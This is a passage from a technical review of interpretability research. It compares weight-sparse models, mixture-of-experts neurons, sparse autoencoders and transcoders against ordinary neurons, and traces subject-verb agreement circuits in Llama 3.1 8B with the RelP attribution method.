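Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the pruning problem by testing single weights on general text. They set one feedforward weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

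To score a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere and $L_f$ the loss with it kept only where $f$ holds, then

$$\mathrm{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \mathrm{score}(f) = \min\big(\mathrm{recovery}(f),\; 1-\mathrm{recovery}(\text{not } f)\big).$$

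For example, if removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004 and keeping it only where the rule holds leaves a rise of 0.00004, recovery is 0.9. The second part of the score checks that the weight does little where the rule doesn't hold. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and covers no more than half of the text. The strictest version requires the average score over ten new samples of text to pass reliably:

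| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on new text | Passes reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights only. Drori's two models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's percentage is more than six times the other's. Weights in sparse models tend to have larger effects, which makes them easier to describe, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report the same ordering among weights with effects of similar size. Even in the sparse models, most weights failed. Some may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, since the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning.

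One neuron in the sparse model from Gao and colleagues fires mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights separate numbers by length, with different weights for one, two and three digits. "Detects numbers" is a fair description of the neuron, and the sparse weights also show how it detects them. In an ordinary model with a residual stream of the same width, the neuron would have 2,048 input weights, and nearly all of them would be impossible to describe separately.

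### Whether sparse weights answer the 2023 conclusion

The four-feature example shows why a limit on weights could succeed where a limit on activations failed. Suppose each feature has its own coordinate in the stream. A neuron that fires on A needs one input weight, and a neuron that fires on A and B needs two. One-hot training doesn't distinguish between these neurons, because each counts as one active neuron. Under a limit on weights, the polysemantic neuron uses up more of the allowed weights. This works only if features do have their own coordinates in the stream, which the limit encourages but doesn't guarantee.

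Gao and colleagues trained their models on cross-entropy and, at the same loss as a dense model, got much smaller circuits and at least some exactly monosemantic neurons. A model can therefore reach a good cross-entropy score without neurons as polysemantic as those in ordinary models. The 2023 explanation, that the problem lies in the loss function, looks too general.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues doubted that changing the architecture could make a language model *fully* monosemantic, and weight-sparse models still aren't, even with 100 to 1,000 times the computation. Gao and colleagues think that layers with millions of neurons might remove the remaining polysemanticity, but they also consider it possible that models of any size benefit from a small amount of superposition.

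### More neurons through mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer needs less compute than a dense layer with the same number of neurons, because most of its neurons aren't used for any given token. If only one expert runs at a time, features in different experts also can't interfere with one another in the hidden layer.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested the idea in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) by adding experts to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. One dense model had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. The mixtures split the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, the model stored fewer features per dimension, so there was less superposition. The dense model's extra superposition gave it a lower loss, though the gap narrowed with more experts.

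This is limited evidence about neurons. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean less superposition, not alignment with neurons, and their hidden layers have no nonlinearity that would favour the neuron axes. They also trained on squared error, the kind of loss that Bricken and colleagues excluded from their conclusion.

### Probing the neurons in experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) studied real language models, six dense and six with experts. It used the sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues, which predict a property of a token from at most $k$ neurons. The 58 properties were 16 parts of speech, 12 kinds of LaTeX formatting, 20 elements of program code and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. Each had 5,000 sample tokens, half with the property and half without. Herbst, Wermter and Lee trained probes on every layer and every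 expert, for $k$ from 1 to 64, and reported the best result for each property.

Probes on a single expert neuron often came close to a perfect F1 score, while probes on a single neuron in a dense model did clearly worse. The gap appeared in all four groups of properties and was largest at $k=1$. To check whether model size explained it, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. The mixture of experts did better, although the dense model uses seven times as many parameters per token.

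The advantage also grew as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored higher than dense models but noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing pushes neurons towards monosemanticity.

The design makes this conclusion less secure than the scores suggest, because it favours models with many experts. A probe on an expert used only the sample tokens that the router sent there. Sparser models therefore had more probes to choose the best one from, and each probe had fewer tokens. The following figures come from the models' dimensions, assuming that the router spreads tokens evenly:

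| Model | Share of experts running per token | Feedforward neurons | Places to probe | Average sample tokens at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | all | 352,256 | 32 | 5,000 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 3,670,016 | 256 | 1,250 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 4,718,592 | 6,144 | 312 |

A quarter of the tokens were used for testing, so an average expert in Qwen3 had about 78 test tokens. Luck will inflate the highest of 6,144 scores from such small tests much more than the highest of 32 scores from tests with 1,250 tokens.

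Routing can also inflate a probe's score. Suppose 95 percent of the sample tokens that reach some expert are nouns. A probe that always answers "noun" then has an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on the original balanced sample, even if the neuron carries no information. Unless the samples are rebalanced for each expert, choosing the expert with the highest score will tend to select cases like this. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already filtered the tokens, and chose this design to measure what happens inside an expert. But a neuron that identifies nouns only among the tokens its expert receives might miss most nouns in ordinary text.

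A fairer test would evaluate every neuron on the same tokens, counting an expert's neurons as zero when the expert doesn't run, and choose the best neuron on one set of tokens and score it on another. A different kind of test suggests that some of the advantage is real. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report that neurons in the experts of Gemma 4 26B A4B matched particular word pairs in 20.1 percent of cases, compared with close to zero in a dense model.

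If mixtures do have cleaner neurons, developers get this benefit without extra work, since they already use mixtures to save computation. But it might not make a model easier to inspect, because mixtures can have many more neurons. OLMoE has three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has thirteen times as many.

### Whether whole experts have one meaning

Herbst and colleagues also argue that each expert as a whole has a describable function, usually a narrow one. One expert in OLMoE closes LaTeX brackets, and one in Qwen3 responds to Iranian provinces and counties. A language model described every expert in 14 layers of three models, using passages where the expert's output was largest. A second language model then tried to recognise further passages from each description, and most descriptions scored above 0.8.

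In a follow-up test, they wrote sentences in which a given expert should promote a particular word. The expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to that word. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select it in 80 percent of cases.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that experts are more coherent than chance but far from having a single subject. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predict when the router picks a given expert, and sorted descriptions of all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had one subject, its 20 features should fall into one group. On average they fell into 10.8 groups in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, while 20 features picked at random would fall into about 16.6.

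The two studies disagree partly because they looked at different tokens. Herbst and colleagues searched two million tokens. In OLMoE, an average expert ran on about 250,000 of them, but its description is based on 20 passages drawn at random from the 40 where its output was largest. Describing a neuron from its top activations has the same problem. Lasy and colleagues studied what brings tokens to an expert, whether or not the expert's output on them is large. Their grouping could also make an expert's role look more varied than it is, because an expert that only closes brackets might receive tokens from many subjects.

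*RouterInterp* also gives a reason to expect mixed experts. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so an expert can handle several of them with little interference, just as neurons in the toy models shared features that were rarely present at once. A second argument is based on load balancing, a training penalty that makes the router use all experts about equally within each batch of text. If a batch covers few subjects, the router has to spread each of them over many experts. This argument seems less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches contain 4 million tokens and probably cover many subjects.

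*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) gives another reason for scepticism. The router is a linear function of the residual stream, so tokens with similar vectors necessarily go to similar experts. On this view, specialised experts reflect how the model arranges its representations, and understanding them is at least as hard as understanding that arrangement.

An expert that handles several subjects can still have neurons that each respond to only one. Each expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons, or about 93 for each of eleven subjects if divided evenly. *RouterInterp* didn't examine those neurons, so its results count against treating an expert as a single unit but don't contradict the probing results. They do undermine one explanation for cleaner neurons, that the router sends each expert only one kind of text.

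## Neurons against learned dictionaries on interpretability scores

Researchers can learn a new set of directions from an ordinary model's activations instead of training a model to have cleaner neurons. These directions form a dictionary, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single feature even where the neurons don't. Anthropic turned to dictionaries after one-hot training failed to give neurons single meanings. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found dictionary features far more interpretable than neurons, but in 2025, Ye and colleagues found the two nearly equally interpretable.

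### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input through a wide hidden layer in which few units are active at once. If $a$ is the vector of a layer's neuron activations, the autoencoder computes

$$f_i(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i\cdot(a-b)+c_i\big), \qquad \hat a = b + \sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i .$$

Each hidden unit $i$ is a feature. The vector $w_i$ and the number $c_i$ determine when the feature is active, and the direction $d_i$, which has length 1, is what it adds to the reconstruction $\hat a$. Training minimises

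$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(a) .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises total activation, which keeps most features at zero on any given token. The number of features can be chosen freely and is usually larger than the number of entries in $a$.

The penalty can lead the autoencoder to treat "both neurons fire together" as a separate feature. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The autoencoder can reconstruct the activation vector $(1,1)$ exactly from the first two directions with activations of 1 each, or from the third alone with an activation of 1.41. The penalty is $2\lambda$ using two directions and $1.41\lambda$ using one, so the autoencoder learns to use the third direction.

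An autoencoder has the same shape as a feedforward layer, with a widening matrix, a nonlinearity and a narrowing matrix, but its target is its own input. A transcoder is closer still, because it learns to imitate what a feedforward layer does. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, defined it as

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,v'_i + c, \qquad z_i(x)=\max(0,\;x\cdot k'_i+b'_i),$$

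and trained it to minimise

$$\lVert \mathrm{FFN}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i(x) .$$

A transcoder has the same formula as the original ReLU layer, but with more hidden units and a penalty on their activations. Each transcoder feature has a key vector and a value vector, as a neuron does, so the two are directly comparable. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features interpretable. They didn't test the layer's own neurons.

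### A feature that no neuron shows

Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with a single block and 512 ReLU neurons, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team focused on one with 4,096, or eight per neuron.

One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises with activation strength, from 25 percent when the feature is barely active to 98 percent in the upper part of its range. Setting the feature to zero makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

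A search through the neurons would have missed the Arabic feature. Bricken and colleagues checked the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron and found only one Arabic example, for a single neuron. The feature's direction has sizeable coefficients (at least 0.1 in magnitude) on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The toy models predicted that features that rarely occur together would share neurons, and two languages rarely appear in the same passage.

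The feature also seems to recur across training runs. A second model, with different random starting weights, yielded a dictionary feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the original feature's.

### Blinded scores over the whole range

Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic feature because it was easy to check. To see whether typical features were also interpretable, one of them scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. The SoLU test had judged units by their top activations. To avoid this, they divided each unit's activation range into 11 evenly spaced intervals and scored intervals separately. The rubric covered how confident the annotator was in an explanation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the activations and the tokens the unit promotes.

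The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, which means the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The annotators of the 2020 Wikipedia model, by contrast, found at least one pattern for every neuron, but they saw only each neuron's 25 strongest inputs.

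Relying on a single annotator from the research team is a weakness, so the automatic tests matter too. Claude, Anthropic's language model, described each unit and then predicted its activations on new text, again across the full range. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to judge which tokens in a list a unit makes more likely. Half the tokens were right, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, and Claude reached 74 percent for features and 58 percent for neurons. This is good evidence because the autoencoder's training uses no information about how its features affect the output. If a description based on a feature's inputs also predicts its effect on the output, the feature probably has a role in the model.

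The dictionary only approximates the layer's activations. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the reduction in loss that the layer provides, or 94.5 percent with the 131,072-feature dictionary. The neurons keep all of it by definition. The features may look cleaner partly because the reconstruction leaves out some of what the layer does.

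### SAEBench on the neurons of Gemma and Llama

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for comparing autoencoders. Ye and colleagues ran it on models' own neurons, treating each neuron's activation as a feature activation and its value vector as the feature's direction, which required no training. They compared the neurons with other researchers' published dictionaries in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the Pythia models surveyed earlier, and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They also tested a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons on each token and sets the rest to zero.

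Four of the tests matter most here:

- **Automatic interpretation.** GPT-4o describes a feature, then uses the description to label 14 new texts as activating it or not. The score is the share of correct labels.
- **Absorption.** A dictionary might have a feature for words that begin with "s" which stays silent on "snake" because a separate snake feature has taken over. The score measures how much of such a first-letter concept other features have absorbed, so lower is better.
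- **Sparse probing.** This is the accuracy of probes that may use only a few features, here five.
- **Spurious correlation removal.** A classifier learns from data in which two properties always coincide, such as profession and gender. The experimenter removes the 20 features most closely tied to the unwanted property and checks whether the classifier improves on balanced data.

The last score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

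$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{before}}} .$$

If accuracy is 60 percent before removal, 65 percent after it, and 90 percent for a classifier trained on unbiased labels, the score is 0.17.

These are the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B:

| | Automatic interpretation | Absorption (lower is better) | Sparse probing | Spurious correlation removal |
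|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.087 | 0.846 | 0.170 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.025 | 0.854 | 0.104 |
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.000 | 0.827 | 0.041 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 0.000 | 0.768 | 0.045 |
| Neurons, randomly initialised model | 0.679 | 0.007 | 0.798 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that dictionaries have a very limited advantage over neurons. The raw scores are close, but they are also close to those in the bottom row, which come from a model that has learned nothing. An automatic interpretation score of 0.7 is low because, as Ye and colleagues describe the test, only two of the 14 texts activate the feature. A judge that always answered "no" would therefore score 0.86, higher than any method in the table.

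The random model is therefore a better baseline. On automatic interpretation, Gemma's neurons score about 30 percent of the way from the random model to the autoencoder. Llama-3.1-8B's neurons score 59 percent of the way, with 0.656 for the random model, 0.751 for neurons and 0.817 for the autoencoder. Using only the ten most active neurons raises this to 90 percent or more in both models, although a random model limited in the same way might score higher too.

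Ye and colleagues note that the differences between methods are smaller than the variation across seeds and layers, but much of that variation should affect all methods alike. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, isolated the noise by running each test five times on the same autoencoder. A difference between two single runs means little unless it reaches about 0.016 on automatic interpretation, or 0.012 on sparse probing with five features. By that standard, the autoencoder's lead of 0.072 over Gemma's neurons is real, and its lead of 0.010 over the ten most active neurons could be noise. The thresholds come from an autoencoder on a different part of Gemma-2-2B, so they are only a rough guide.

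The neurons' best and worst scores are the least informative. Their absorption score is perfect, but the random model's is nearly perfect too, so the test seems to detect a fault of sparse dictionaries rather than a strength of neurons. Their low score for removing spurious correlations comes from a test that Chanin advises against using at all. In synthetic data with known features, a dictionary containing exactly the right features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. When the test removed 50 or more features, better autoencoders tended to score lower.

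### The human test

One of the researchers also looked at 50 features from each source in Gemma-2-2B, in random order and without labels. For each feature, the researcher saw the ten texts that activated it most strongly. A superficial feature responds to something like a particular word, and a conceptual one responds to a topic or idea.

| | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
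| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The number of conceptual features is almost the same in every row, as Ye and colleagues emphasise, but the transcoder has 27 interpretable features and the neurons have 14. With samples of 50, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On this test, neurons tie with the autoencoder and the transcoder is clearly ahead, mostly in superficial features.

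The counts also depend heavily on the annotator's standards. Here, 15 of 50 autoencoder features passed, compared with 38 of 50 in the blind test by Dunefsky and colleagues, though that test used a different model.

### Wider layers and unmatched features

Ye and colleagues compared seven Pythia models with feedforward hidden layers of 2,048 to 20,480 neurons and found that neurons in wider layers were not reliably more interpretable. An improvement might be expected if dictionaries work because they have more units. Automatic interpretation scores drifted down from 0.727 to 0.693. Sparse probing scores went up and down, from 0.802 in the narrowest layer to 0.870 at 16,384 neurons and 0.818 in the widest.

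The experiment is limited evidence about width because it doesn't show what would happen if one widened the hidden layer and changed nothing else. The wider layers belong to larger models, which probably have more features to represent as well as more neurons. In all of these models, the hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream.

Ye and colleagues then asked whether the transcoder's features were the same as the neurons'. For each of the transcoder's 16,384 features in Gemma-2-2B, they looked for the neuron with the most similar value vector. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

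| | Transcoder features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match above 0.9 | 527 (3.2%) | 527 (5.7%) |
| Closest match below 0.3 | 10,835 (66%) | 3,780 (41%) |

Two-thirds of the transcoder's features therefore have no counterpart among the neurons, yet 28 percent of those sampled were conceptual. Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may have separated features that the neurons mix, or learned features that the layer doesn't use.

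The count can't be used to choose between them. A feature that was an equal mixture of 12 neurons with value vectors at right angles would have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29, to each neuron, so it would count as unmatched even if it described the layer perfectly. The Arabic feature, which draws on at least 27 neurons, is of this general kind, and experiments showed that it affects the model's predictions.

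### Depth and gating explain little

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-block model with plain ReLU neurons, whereas the other study used Gemma and Llama, which have dozens of blocks and gated neurons. Perhaps neurons are easier to interpret in modern models.

Results from a much larger model count against depth as the explanation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. By the automatic method of the 2023 study, 100 random features were again significantly more interpretable than 100 random neurons. The neurons they inspected by hand typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

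Most of the features also didn't closely match any single neuron. Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 percent of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

The Pythia results support the same conclusion. Neurons in the 16,384-neuron layer of a 32-block model scored 0.702 on automatic interpretation, slightly lower than those in the 2,048-neuron layer of a 6-block model.

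Pythia's neurons aren't gated, so they also provide a comparison for judging whether gating makes neurons more interpretable. They scored between 0.693 and 0.734 on automatic interpretation, compared with 0.710 for Gemma's gated neurons and 0.751 for Llama's. Gating might help a little in Llama, but the models differ in many other ways, and there is no sign of a benefit in Gemma.

### Strong activations and weak ones

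The range of activations tested seems to matter much more. Bricken and colleagues scored units across their whole activation range, while Ye and colleagues showed people only the ten texts that activated a unit most strongly. A neuron with one dominant meaning and several weaker ones would do badly in the first test and well in the second.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this directly in Gemma 3 4B by scoring how easily a unit's activating texts can be told apart from those of other units. Neurons and transcoder features scored about equally well on the texts that activated them most strongly. When the texts came from the whole activation range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further. This comparison is the best single piece of evidence on the disagreement because only the choice of texts changed. They also found that a neuron's broader activations form several coherent clusters, as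 expected if it had several meanings.

The SAEBench results fit this explanation. Keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token discards most weak activations. In Gemma, this raised the automatic interpretation score from 0.710 to 0.772, close to the score of a learned dictionary. But those ten neurons account for only 16 percent of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70 percent for the autoencoder, which uses about 100 features per token.

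### What the dictionaries learned from

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder on neuron activations, so every feature is a combination of neurons. Ye and colleagues tested autoencoders trained on the layer's output instead. In Gemma-2-2B, that output sums the contributions of 9,216 neurons into a vector of 2,304 numbers, and the autoencoder learns its features from that sum.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) suggests that this is a real handicap. It used a model in which each feedforward output is, by design, the sum of a few value vectors, so the true vectors were known. A transcoder, which is trained on the layer's input as well as its output, recovered vectors whose average similarity to the true ones was 53 percent higher than for an autoencoder trained on the output alone.

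The 2025 comparison may therefore have tested neurons against a weak autoencoder. The human test supports this, since the transcoder had almost twice as many interpretable features as the autoencoder. The automatic scores barely support it, because they were nearly equal, at 0.790 and 0.782. The autoencoders in Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on the residual stream, which is even further from the neurons, yet they still scored higher than the neurons. The training data probably matter, but they can't be the whole explanation.

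The dictionaries also differed in size. The 2023 dictionary had eight features per neuron, and the one for Gemma had fewer than two. With more features, each can be narrower, and so should be easier to describe. Ye and colleagues list the fixed size of their dictionaries as a limitation, but also cite earlier work in which larger dictionaries weren't always better.

### Scores that random networks nearly match

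A test that can barely separate a trained model from an untrained one will also have trouble separating neurons from a dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that the problem extends to dictionaries. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while forcing each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.88 on automatic interpretation, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On sparse probing, even autoencoders with directions fixed at random could match ordinary ones, with both scoring 0.70 in one setting.

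The result is less serious than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine of at least 0.8. Up to 36 percent of a direction's squared length could still lie along other directions, and the vectors that determine when a feature fires were trained without this constraint. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed those vectors at random values instead, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7. Automatic interpretation can therefore detect a bad dictionary, but it responds weakly to smaller differences in quality.

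Sparse probing has a similar weakness. On the synthetic data Chanin used, nearly every trained autoencoder had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, but their similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. We would therefore expect methods to nearly tie on such a test whether or not they are equally good.

As a control in the 2023 study, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their model and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the dictionary's features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. They judged the features by inspecting them rather than by scoring them. An automatic test would probably give a single-token feature a perfect score, because "fires on the word 'file'" is an easy description to apply.

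### Rare phrases

The strongest support for neurons since 2025 comes from sparse probing. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on 113 classification tasks. They treated a gated neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features and kept only the most active ones. The neurons matched or beat the transcoder in every model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which builds circuits from neurons, argues that any new dictionary method should be compared with neurons.

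The transcoders consistently did better on one kind of task, detecting a particular two-word phrase, so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 more phrases. The best neuron for each phrase still had an average AUC of 0.988, meaning that an occurrence of the phrase activated it more strongly than a comparison text 98.8 percent of the time. They then checked what activated each chosen unit most strongly in ordinary web text. It was the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases for the transcoder features, but almost never for the neurons.

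Both results can be true because the phrases, like paper titles in Pythia, are much rarer in ordinary text than in the test data. If a phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens and 1.2 percent of the other tokens activate the neuron more strongly, there are about 1,200 stronger activations for every occurrence of the phrase. Dictionaries therefore have their clearest advantage on rare, specific features like these phrases and Arabic script, which the toy models predict will have to share neurons.

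## Tracing Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour through its neurons

Benchmarks such as SAEBench score one unit at a time, but to explain why a model gave a particular answer, a researcher needs a list of the units that produced it, preferably a short one. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), a team from Transluce and Stanford University compared such lists in Llama 3.1 8B. Lists of neurons were about as short as lists of sparse autoencoder features, but only after the team changed where in the layer they measured neurons and how they ranked them.

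### Scoring a circuit

The nodes of a circuit are neurons or dictionary features, each at one token position, so a neuron that matters at two positions counts as two nodes. Each edge has a weight that measures how much one node affects another.

To test a circuit $C$, the team fixed every node outside it at its average activation and ran the model. They then measured $m$, the gap between the model's scores (logits) for the right answer and for a wrong one. Write $m(M)$ for this gap in the intact model and $m(C)$ for the gap when only the circuit runs normally. Write $m(\bar C)$ for the gap when everything except the circuit runs normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the gap when every node is fixed. With each gap averaged over the test inputs,

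$$\mathrm{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose the gap is 4 in the intact model and 0 with everything fixed. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives a gap of 0.2, the circuit's completeness is 0.05.

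Both scores are necessary because models can have backup neurons. If either of two neurons can perform a task alone, a circuit containing just one of them is perfectly faithful. But its completeness is 1, the worst value, because the other neuron still performs the task when the circuit is switched off.

The test was subject-verb agreement, using a benchmark from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Each example pairs the start of a sentence with a version in which one noun changes from singular to plural or the reverse, so that the verb has to change too:

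| Subtask | Sentence and verb | Changed sentence and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

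For each subtask, the team used 300 pairs to rank the nodes by an attribution score, which estimates each node's effect on the gap. They took the highest-ranked nodes as the circuit and tested it on 40 other pairs.

### Before the narrowing matrix

Earlier circuit studies that used "neurons" as a baseline usually took them from the feedforward layer's output, after the narrowing matrix $W_2$. These are coordinates of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, not neurons in the sense used here. When the team measured activations before $W_2$, they found circuits of similar quality that were about 100 times smaller.

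They suggest that this is because the hidden layer has a privileged basis and the layer's output doesn't. Suppose one neuron carries the whole signal that the subject is plural. Before $W_2$, a circuit needs only one node to include this signal. After $W_2$, the signal is a multiple of the neuron's value vector, which generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 coordinates of the stream, so a circuit could need thousands of nodes to keep most of it.

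The attribution scores fit this account. Neurons' scores vary more than those of output coordinates and include more extreme values, so the top few neurons contribute more of the total effect. Important neurons also occur in layers throughout the model, whereas the important output coordinates are concentrated in the last two layers.

The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the hidden layer also has 3.5 times as many units as the output. A good control would randomly rotate the hidden activations and trace circuits in the rotated axes. This would keep the number of units the same and remove only their alignment with the nonlinearity.

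### What RelP freezes

With integrated gradients, the usual attribution method, circuits built from neurons still had to be somewhat larger than those built from autoencoder features. Integrated gradients works like the score for knowledge neurons in BERT, but it averages the gradient at points between the changed sentence and the original one. The team used ten points, each of which requires a backward pass through the model.

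The team replaced it with RelP, or relevance patching, which needs one backward pass. It first runs the model normally on the original sentence, then simplifies four operations for the backward pass:

- Normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size. RelP treats this divisor as a fixed number.
- Attention adds up vectors from different tokens, with weights that depend on the text. RelP holds the weights fixed.
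- In Swish, RelP holds the sigmoid factor fixed, which leaves a constant times $z$.
- In a gated neuron, RelP halves the gradient that passes through the product of the two factors.

The score of a neuron with activation $v$ is then

$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $x$ is the original sentence, $x'$ is the changed one, and the gradient comes from the simplified model. One backward pass gives this gradient for every neuron at once.

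A single pass is enough because a linear function has the same slope everywhere, so averaging its slope at ten points gives the same answer as measuring it at one. After the freezing, everything is linear except the gated product. Along a straight path from zero to the actual input, the slope of that product grows in proportion to the distance from zero, so its average is half its final value, and RelP therefore halves the gradient. If a neuron's two factors are 3 and 2, its value is 6, but without the halving each factor would receive 6 units of credit, for a total of 12.

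Freezing the sigmoid also avoids a weakness of plain gradients. Swish reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, at $z = -1.28$, where its slope is zero, so multiplying $z$ by the slope would give this input no credit. With the sigmoid fixed at 0.22, the credit is $-1.28 \times 0.22 \approx -0.28$, which equals Swish's output.

RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses any effect a neuron may have by changing which tokens an attention head attends to. However, the team scored the resulting circuits on the unmodified model, so a bad ranking of neurons would have produced bad scores.

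Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, had introduced the method for larger components. They checked it against the slow but direct approach of swapping activations between two inputs and measuring the effect. For feedforward outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated at 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for plain gradients. But on a benchmark that builds circuits from attention heads and whole feedforward layers, RelP only tied with the best plain-gradient method in Llama 3.1.

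### Two hundred neurons

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's total, had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness when averaged over the four agreement subtasks. RelP only slightly improved the circuits of autoencoders trained on feedforward outputs and did not improve those of residual stream autoencoders, so neuron circuits were no longer worse than autoencoder circuits.

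Pairs of nearly identical sentences are hard to construct for most behaviours, so the team also ranked nodes using only the original sentences, with zero in place of $v(x')$. The circuits made of neurons were again smaller than those made of the alternatives.

The connections between neurons are far less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, it took about 100,000 edges to get above 80 percent faithfulness. A diagram of that size is too large to read, so the result is much stronger evidence that a short list of neurons can account for the model's behaviour than that there is a simple explanation of how those neurons work together.

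### From Dallas to Austin

The team then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic had used transcoder features to trace how a Claude model answers this question, and found that the model first works out the state and then its capital.

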